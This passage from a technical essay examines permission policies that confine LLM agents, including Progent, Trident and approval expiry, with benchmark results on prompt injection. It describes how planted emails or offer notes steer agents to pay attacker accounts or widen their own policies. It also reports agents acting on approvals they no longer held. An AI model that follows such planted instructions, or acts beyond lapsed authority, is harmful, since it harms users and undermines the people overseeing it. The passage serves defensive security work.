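| P5 | the checker blocked `send_email` | none | same as P4 |

The attacker's email misleads the agent, but after the block it still posts the summary to Slack and finishes the task.

If the attacker's email had also manipulated the model that drafts policies, P4 would have included `send_email`. The solver would have classed that as an expansion, and the approver could have refused it. But the legitimate change from P1 to P2 was also an expansion that came from an email. The solver can't determine which email the user meant the agent to follow, so the approver has to know that the user asked the agent to follow Alice's list and not anything else in the inbox.

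### What Progent guarantees

Every update that Progent applies without approval is a narrowing, so A(P') ⊆ A(P). Between approvals, the allowed sets therefore form a chain that can shrink or stay the same but never grow. In the example, the chain after the approval of P2 is:

A(P2) ⊇ A(P3) = A(P4) = A(P5)

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker completely controls what the drafting model writes, because the solver checks the draft itself.

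The guarantee would fail if Progent let mixed changes through automatically. Suppose an update changed the Slack recipient:

```
before   allow send_slack_msg to alice
after    allow send_slack_msg to bob
```

A message to `bob` is a new call, so this mixed change counts as an expansion and needs approval. If Progent compared only the sizes of the two sets, a series of such swaps could redirect the messages to anyone without approval.

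The solver compares each draft with the current policy, not with the widest one the approver has accepted. After P3, letting the agent message any Slack user would need a new approval, even though P2 allowed it. A mistaken narrowing can remove a permission the task still needs. An attacker might cause such a narrowing deliberately, since the drafting model reads outside text and narrowings apply automatically. This could stop the task, but it couldn't give the agent any new calls.

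### Who approves, and how

A team can set Progent to refuse every expansion, accept every expansion or send each one to a person. The team can also have Progent automatically accept expansions for chosen tools, such as those that read only trusted local data. Commercial products offer similar choices. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists 15 production systems that can pause an agent for approval. Cursor, for example, lets administrators choose whether to allow an action, show a warning, require stronger confirmation or deny it.

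For the report agent, the team could automatically approve requests to read more files under `reports/` in staging and send any request for delete access to a person. It could also forbid deletion in production with what Shi and colleagues call a generic policy, a fixed set of rules that Progent checks before the task's own policy. Updates to the task's policy can't override a forbid rule in the generic policy, so Progent would still block deletions in production if a tired approver accepted delete on `*` halfway through a task.

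This protection covers only calls that pass through Progent. Users can run Progent as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tool servers, without changing the agent's code, but the proxy can't control tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools too by adding Progent to the agent's code.

### Results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested these settings on AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads and records whether the agent carries them out. GPT-4o powered the agent and wrote the policies. A generic policy allowed harmless read-only tools throughout.

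| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy kept unchanged | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion accepted | 1.0% |
| Person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent also completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On ASB, another benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

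The 1.0% result provides little evidence about the approval step, because the approver in that test accepted every expansion. The first policy accounts for 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points by which attack success fell. Automatically refusing every expansion reduced successful attacks more than accepting them all.

The 0% result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients or add an attacker's address. It therefore shows what careful review could achieve, not how well ordinary users would do. The tests also left out two attacks that tried to make the agent choose a different hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop an attacker from influencing a choice between permitted options.

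Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so an approver could have ignored the other 94%. The 6% figure may be low because few AgentDojo tasks have needs that emerge along the way. Xiang and colleagues count 6 of 97 tasks that require a new plan or policy, while *Trident*, using a broader definition, counts 20 that depend on outside data. Even a low share of expansions can mean an interruption in most tasks. *Trident* reports between 1.06 and 1.62 approval requests per attacked run in its tests of Progent on AgentDojo with four newer models.

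### Tests with newer models and harder tasks

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o used here is now old. Later tests with newer models, harder tasks or both have had more mixed results.

Sharma and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the policies. With Sonnet 5, Progent let through 10.3% of unneeded calls, weighted by harm, when it updated its policy and about 16% when it kept its first policy. With Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1% and 16.2%. Updating therefore helps even in tasks that never need wider access, because it removes access as the agent learns exactly which file or recipient it needs.

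Those updates sometimes removed too much. With Sonnet 5, Progent refused 325 (22.7%) of the 1,432 calls that the agent was entitled to make. It allowed 16 calls at one point in a task but refused them at another, although the task permitted both orders. The agent still completed 87.6% of tasks, the same share as without Progent.

Longer tasks suffered much more. For Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, this was the main concern. They wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan in response to what it finds, such as logging in before it can complete a purchase. The tasks took about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and gave the agent more tools. With the 2025 version of Progent, at most 1.7% of attacks succeeded, but the agents also got much less done:

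| Model | Tasks completed without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% |

Li and colleagues found that the drafting model did poorly at assigning the right permissions when there were many tools. Its errors accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. An agent that can do very little is also hard to exploit, so the low attack rate is less impressive than it looks. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may write better policies.

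*NOMOS* (2026) reran Progent's public code on AgentDojo's banking tasks with an open-weight model to see which attacks still succeed, and 16 did. Twelve were in two tasks that ask the agent to pay a bill, and the other four were in refund tasks where the recipient comes from the transaction history. All of these tasks require the agent to send money to an account that the user's request doesn't name.

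*Trident* tested this kind of task more directly with a new benchmark, ReplanInject. In 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on outside text that contains the attacker's instruction. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded in 68.1% of runs without a defense and in 33.1% with Progent when the approver accepted every update. Across four models, the rate with Progent ranged from 7.0% to 41.8%.

In one task, the agent must compare two equipment offers and pay the chosen supplier's usual account, as listed in past transactions. A note planted in one offer gives a different account. In two of three runs with GPT-4.1 and every update approved, an update widened the policy and Progent then let the agent pay the attacker. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks aimed at the updating step and found only slight increases in attack success, but they used AgentDojo, where few tasks need such an update.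 Trident's developers designed ReplanInject to test their own approach, so it may favor Trident, but the weakness it reveals in Progent comes from letting the drafting model read outside text.

### What the approver still has to judge

Progent's check shows the approver that an update adds something, but not how much. A mid-task request therefore needs a count and a worst-case example, just as a request made in advance does. A program can produce both while the agent waits.

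A broad request can also hide the attacker's goal. "Allow payments to any account" permits a payment to the attacker's account without mentioning it. This may explain some of the attacks that succeeded on ReplanInject even when *Trident* assumed an ideal reviewer, who would reject any request that named the attacker's target. Between 5.8% and 11.9% of attacks on Progent succeeded without any such request appearing first.

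If the approver wrongly accepts a wider policy, Progent's guarantee doesn't correct the mistake, because Progent treats that policy as the new starting point and only keeps later updates within it. Approval fatigue makes such mistakes more likely.

An attacker may not need an expansion. In the Slack example, P3 limits the recipient but not the text, so a planted email could still make the agent post a false summary to the user. The solver also compares individual calls, so it can miss the quota effects described earlier.

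### Approving one call or changing the policy

Progent's approver decides whether to accept a new policy, even if the agent needs only one more call. Trident lets the user either approve one exact call or ask for an amendment, which adds a rule to the policy for the rest of the task.

Trident also divides the work between three language models. One plans the task without seeing raw outside text. Another reads that text but can't call tools. It returns either answers from a fixed list, such as yes or no, or sealed values that the planner can pass on without reading. The third writes policies using only trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool definitions. An ordinary program called the reference monitor checks everything the models produce.

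An administrator sets the outer limit in a root policy, which nobody can change during the task. The policy for a particular task is narrower. For the report agent, they might be:

```
root policy   allow read, list, delete on reports/*   in staging
task policy   allow read, list on reports/*           in staging
```

If the agent tries to delete `payroll/may.csv`, the monitor refuses the call without asking anyone, because the root policy doesn't allow it. The root policy allows the agent to delete `reports/tmp/chart-07.png` but the task policy doesn't, so the monitor can ask the user whether to approve that call.

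If the user approves the call, the monitor checks the root policy again and runs the call once, with exactly the arguments the user saw. The task policy doesn't change, so the permission delta is empty and the same call would need approval again. If the user asks for an amendment, the policy-writing model drafts it from the user's words. Unlike Progent's drafting model, it isn't given the tool result that prompted the request. The monitor checks the draft against the root policy, and the user confirms it before it takes effect. The new rule can have a limit on its uses, and it expires when the task ends.

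Some needs don't require either step. An administrator can prepare a rule with a blank, such as one that allows a single payment of up to $5,000 to an account on a vendor record. The monitor fills in the account during the task, but only from the company's own records. The caterer's email can influence which approved vendor gets paid, but it can't supply a new account number.

No attack in ReplanInject succeeded against Trident when an ideal reviewer handled its requests, and at most 4.8% succeeded when the reviewer approved every request. Under attack, agents using Trident completed 54.2% to 74.2% of tasks, compared with 33.9% to 68.7% for agents using Progent. Completion rates were much lower, between 22.0% and 41.4%, on tasks where outside text determined which actions to take. With GPT-4.1, Trident cost 3.8 times as much to run as Progent.

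Trident made about one approval request per attacked run, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of those requests showed the attacker's call. *Trident* estimates that at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed if users wrongly approved one in ten of the dangerous requests. That assumption is optimistic, because people in Anthropic's test of permission prompts accepted more than eight in ten dangerous commands. At that approval rate, the share of attacks that succeed would be closer to 4.8%.

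The monitor also approves a call on the user's behalf if all the call's inputs come from trusted sources. This reduces prompts and suits a system built to stop planted instructions, but it offers less protection against an agent's own mistakes. If the report agent picked the wrong file from a trusted list, Trident could delete the file without prompting the user, as long as the root policy allowed the deletion.

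For the report agent, the better choice depends mainly on how many calls it needs and whether anyone can list them in advance:

| Need that appears during the task | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Delete one duplicate, `reports/may-copy.csv` | Approve the exact call, since there is no reason to allow further deletions |
| Delete 40 temporary files, one call each | Amend the policy to allow delete on `reports/tmp/*` in staging, at most 50 times |
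| Delete the same 40 files in a single call that lists them | Approve the exact call after checking the list |
| Delete temporary files that the agent will create later in the task | Amend the policy, since the names don't exist yet |

An amendment is a permission change like any other, so the approver should see what it adds and how many files it reaches. Trident checks only that the amendment stays within the root policy. Under the root policy above, an amendment allowing delete on `reports/*` would pass that check and let the agent delete all 400 reports.

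An exact call can still have the wrong effect if the situation changes before it runs. Suppose the user approves deleting `reports/may-copy.csv` because the original still exists, and then someone deletes the original. The same call would now destroy the only copy. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that two common agent toolkits, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, run approved calls without rechecking the approval or the state of outside systems. The paper also describes tests of five models on tasks where an approval or the facts behind it could change. When nothing alerted the agents to a change, they mostly went ahead with actions they no longer had authority to take.

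The paper proposes an approval that expires, works once and covers one exact effect. The service that makes the change checks that the approval is still valid and marks it as used in the same step. For the duplicate report, the approval would record the versions of both files, and the storage service would reject the deletion if either had changed.

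## When approved access widens without an edit

The system recomputes the digests in the report agent's approval record just before it applies the new policy. After that, the policy can stay the same for months while the files, groups, roles and tools it refers to change. Any of these changes can widen the agent's effective access:

| What changes | Example | Event that should trigger a new comparison |
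|---|---|---|
| New objects match a wildcard | the personnel team starts saving salary reviews in `reports/hr/` | a new subfolder, owner or sensitivity label, or a file count above an agreed limit |
| A resource moves into a covered folder | someone moves `payroll/may.csv` to `reports/` | a move, rename or link into the folder |
| A group gains members | a contractor joins a mailing list the agent may write to | a membership change in any group that the policy names or the agent belongs to |
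| A provider adds operations to a role it manages | AWS adds the right to create roles | a new version of the role, or a new operation that matches a pattern in it |
| A tool server adds or changes tools | a file server adds `share_file` | a change notice, a reconnection, a new server version or a changed tool list |

For the first two rows, a solver would find no difference, because `reports/*` already matched every possible name under `reports/`. The team has to run the selector against a fresh inventory instead. Suppose the folder has grown since the approval, and 30 of the new files are salary reviews:

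```
policy              allow read, list on reports/*   in staging
at approval         400 files     800 method-file pairs
three months later  650 files   1,300 method-file pairs
```

Only 60 of the 500 new pairs involve salary reviews. The rest are new reports, which the team wanted the wildcard to cover. An alert for every new file would make the important ones hard to find, so it is better to watch for new subfolders, owners and labels.

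A group can widen access in two ways. If an administrator adds the agent's account to a group, the agent gains the group's permissions, as `report_reader` did when it was added to `table_maintenance`. If the policy names a group as the recipient of a report, the agent can also send the report to anyone who later joins that group.

### Roles that a provider edits

AWS writes policies, called managed policies, that customers can attach to their users and roles but can't edit. When AWS changes one, the new version automatically applies to every identity that uses it, as AWS's *Choose between managed policies and inline policies* explains. On 29 August 2025, for example, AWS gave an administrator policy in SageMaker Unified Studio, its workspace for data and machine learning, permission to create service-linked roles, which let an AWS service act in the customer's account.

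AWS (2025) notes that adding a permission to an existing policy doesn't disrupt or remove any feature. If a change could affect customers, AWS may publish a new policy instead. This keeps customers' software running, but a policy's permissions can expand without anyone having to accept the change.

AWS publishes dated logs of these changes, with RSS feeds that a team can use to trigger a new check. The team can also save a copy of each managed policy it uses and run CheckNoNewAccess on the saved and current versions every day.

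Neither method catches a new operation that matches an existing pattern. One AWS read-only policy allows `Get*` and `List*` in the Access Analyzer service. If AWS added an operation to that service whose name starts with `Get`, the policy would allow it without an edit, so nothing would appear in the change log. Copying the policy into a customer-managed one stops AWS's edits but keeps the patterns. To keep the set of allowed operations fixed, the team has to list each one by its exact name.

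### Notices from tool servers

The Model Context Protocol includes a notice for changed tool lists, but servers don't have to support it. The protocol's current specification, in *Subscriptions* (2026), requires a client to request the notice when it opens a stream. The server's reply lists the types of notice it will send and leaves out any it doesn't support, so a client that ignores the reply could wait for notices that never come.

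Clients can also miss notices when a connection breaks. A server that runs on the user's machine loses the subscription, so the client has to request it again. For servers reached over the web, the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed the redelivery of missed messages, according to its list of changes. A client also may not act on the notices it receives. In a thread titled *MCP* on Cursor's forum, users complain about notices that have no effect during a session.

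Each tool list also comes with a freshness time, which is how long the client can reasonably reuse the list (five minutes in the specification's example). But Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes this time as a hint, and the server may change its tools before the time runs out. McCaffrey (2026) proposed the freshness time in *TTL for List Results*, partly because many clients and servers struggle to keep long streams open. McCaffrey warns that a faulty or malicious server could set a very long time and leave clients with an outdated list, but considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore the hint.

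A safer routine is to fetch the full tool list at the start of each run and after each reconnection, then compare its digest with the approved list's digest. The client should use the agent's own credential, because a server may offer different tools to different users. If the digests don't match, the client should withhold any new or changed tools until someone has reviewed them. The policy should also name each tool, since a grant for "every tool on this server" includes any tools the server adds later.

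This routine can't detect a change in the server's code if the tools keep the same names, descriptions and schemas. A team that runs the server itself can pin its version and repeat the side-effect tests before each upgrade. If another company runs the server, the team may never learn of an upgrade, so it has to rely on a narrow credential to limit what the tools can do.

### Checks right after a grant takes effect

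A few test calls can show whether the service enforces the grant that the approver accepted. The report agent's grant allows deletion under `reports/tmp/` in staging, with at most 50 files per run, for two hours. All the files in these tests are throwaways:

| Test call | Expected result | Part of the grant tested |
|---|---|---|
| delete `reports/tmp/check-1.txt` in staging | succeeds | the grant works |
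| delete `reports/check-2.txt` in staging | fails | folder |
| delete `reports/tmp-check/3.txt` in staging | fails | end of the prefix |
| delete `reports/tmp/check-4.txt` in production | fails | environment |
| share `reports/tmp/check-5.txt` with a test account | fails | method |
| delete a 51st test file in one run | fails | cap |
| delete `reports/tmp/check-6.txt` in staging after two hours | fails | expiry |

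Each call that should fail differs from the call that should succeed in only one part of the grant. If a call that should fail succeeds, the team knows which part is wrong.

A call can also fail for a reason unrelated to permissions, such as a misspelled path. An administrator should create every test file in advance, check that the error is a refusal of permission, and confirm that the file still exists afterwards. For the expiry test, the team should try both the old token and a newly requested one, in case the agent can still renew its access. If a change takes time to spread through the system, the team should repeat the tests later.

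It is worth making each call twice, once through the agent's tools and once directly with its credential, as the PocketOS agent did with `curl`. If only the direct call succeeds, the agent's policy is the only barrier, so the team should narrow the credential.

The calls that should fail are more important. Someone notices missing access because the agent's task stops. But when there is too much access, the system works normally and nobody complains, as Shen (2023) points out in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques*. Shen gives the example of the bank Capital One, which discovered a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the initial misconfiguration.

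Excess access often comes from quick fixes. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of how administrators resolved access-denied problems, which found that 38.1% of the fixes granted too much access.

### Detecting changes from logs

Xiang, Wu and colleagues built a tool called P-DIFF to catch such mistakes. They designed it for systems such as websites and firewalls, years before today's AI agents. P-DIFF reads access logs, which record who tried to do what to which object and whether the system allowed it. It uses these records to infer the access rules and when they changed.

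The main difficulty is deciding whether several changed results come from one rule or from many. P-DIFF counts how often the result switches between "allow" and "deny":

CC = Σ |yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ|

Here yᵢ is the result of the i-th access, coded as 0 or 1. P-DIFF chooses the grouping with the fewest switches. Take two logs for a folder with two files:

```
log 1   file 1 deny,  file 2 deny,   file 1 allow,  file 2 allow
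log 2   file 1 deny,  file 1 allow,  file 2 deny,   file 2 allow
```

In the first log, a single rule for the folder would have switched once, while separate rules for the files would have switched twice in total. P-DIFF therefore infers that someone opened access to the whole folder. In the second log, a single rule would have switched three times and separate rules twice in total, so P-DIFF infers two separate changes.

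P-DIFF found 93 of 99 policy changes across five systems, with detection rates from 86% to 100% per system. It also raised 12 false alarms, for a precision of about 89% (93 ÷ 105). The changes it missed were mainly on objects that people rarely accessed.

Only 25 of the 99 changes were real. They came from Wikipedia's 2007 records, and P-DIFF found all of them without a false alarm. The researchers had no history of policy changes for the other four systems, so they generated 74 changes at random and rewrote the logged results to match. P-DIFF found 68 of the 74.

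Logs have one advantage over policy files, which is that they record what the system actually did. They can reveal an error in enforcement, such as the file server that opened `/mnt/finance/data-archived` when the policy named only `/mnt/finance/data`. But they can't reveal access that nobody has used:

```
policy A   allow delete on reports/tmp/*
policy B   allow delete on *
log        40 deletions under reports/tmp/, all allowed
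```

Both policies could have produced this log, so no analysis of it can determine whether the agent could also have deleted the payroll files. By default, P-DIFF alerts administrators when the system allows a kind of access it used to deny. If the agent's first deletion outside `reports/tmp/` is harmful, the alert comes too late to prevent it.

A team can partly fill this gap by repeating the calls that should fail, perhaps once a day, on throwaway files and logging the refusals. If one of the calls succeeds, the team learns about the new access before the agent has used it. The tests cover only the boundaries someone chose to test, so they don't replace a comparison of the policies.

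### Removing permissions that nobody uses

Unused access is very common. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

Usage records can help a team find permissions it might remove. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a service that lists permissions no one has used for 90 days, updates the list every 24 hours and can suggest a narrower policy. Customers can't change the 90-day period in that service, but they can choose the period when they set up their own AWS analyzer.

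AWS's separate "last accessed" reports cover individual management actions but not operations on data, such as deleting a file from storage. They also omit `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to a service, which can be very powerful. Their service-level data includes refused attempts, so the daily tests could make a service look used even if every call to it failed. AWS recommends its CloudTrail logs as the authoritative record.

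Even a complete record of the methods an agent uses wouldn't show that a selector is too broad. If the report agent had delete on `*` and used it on 40 temporary files, delete would count as a used permission, even though the agent had never deleted any of the other 191,960 files. To find the excess access, the team has to compare the files the agent deleted with the files the selector matches.

*AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, part of AWS's guidance on AI agents, recommends combining automated analysis with human review. Software can scan every agent's role daily, while people decide whether the team expected a recent change, whether the agent's access still suits its job, and whether it will soon need a permission it hasn't been using. AWS argues that automation alone produces findings nobody acts on, and that manual reviews alone happen too rarely. It recommends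 reviewing the findings weekly and holding formal reviews more often for agents that can change production data than for those that only provide information.

AWS also recommends immediate alerts when someone edits an agent's policy or role. Those alerts wouldn't fire when someone moves a payroll file into `reports/` or an outside server adds a tool, so a team still needs the other triggers.

### Permissions for rare tasks

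An unused permission may still be needed for a rare task. Suppose the report agent deletes old archives once a year. With a 90-day period, the service would list that permission as unused for about 275 days of the year. Lack of use is a reason to ask the owner about a permission, but it doesn't prove that the permission is unnecessary.

However, needing access once a year doesn't justify holding it all year. The team can remove the permission and schedule a two-hour grant for the day of the clean-up.

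For needs that are harder to schedule, a team could use the temporary access that Parkinson and colleagues propose. The agent can get extra permissions within an outer limit set by its owner, and repeated requests prompt the owner to consider making those permissions permanent. A team could then remove a permission from everyday use while still allowing the rare task that needs it.

Emergencies are the hardest case because an agent that restores a failed database at night may not be able to wait for an approver. The team could approve the restore in advance and have the system activate the permission only when monitoring confirms the failure. The team should also rehearse the procedure, or it may discover during a real outage that the permission doesn't work. If activation would take too long, the team may have to keep the permission active, with a named owner and a date for the next review.

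Removing a permission can break a workflow that nobody remembered. AWS stores up to five versions of a customer managed policy, so the team can easily restore an earlier one. But doing so also brings back any other permissions removed since then, so the team should first compare the old version with the current policy, as it would for any other expansion.
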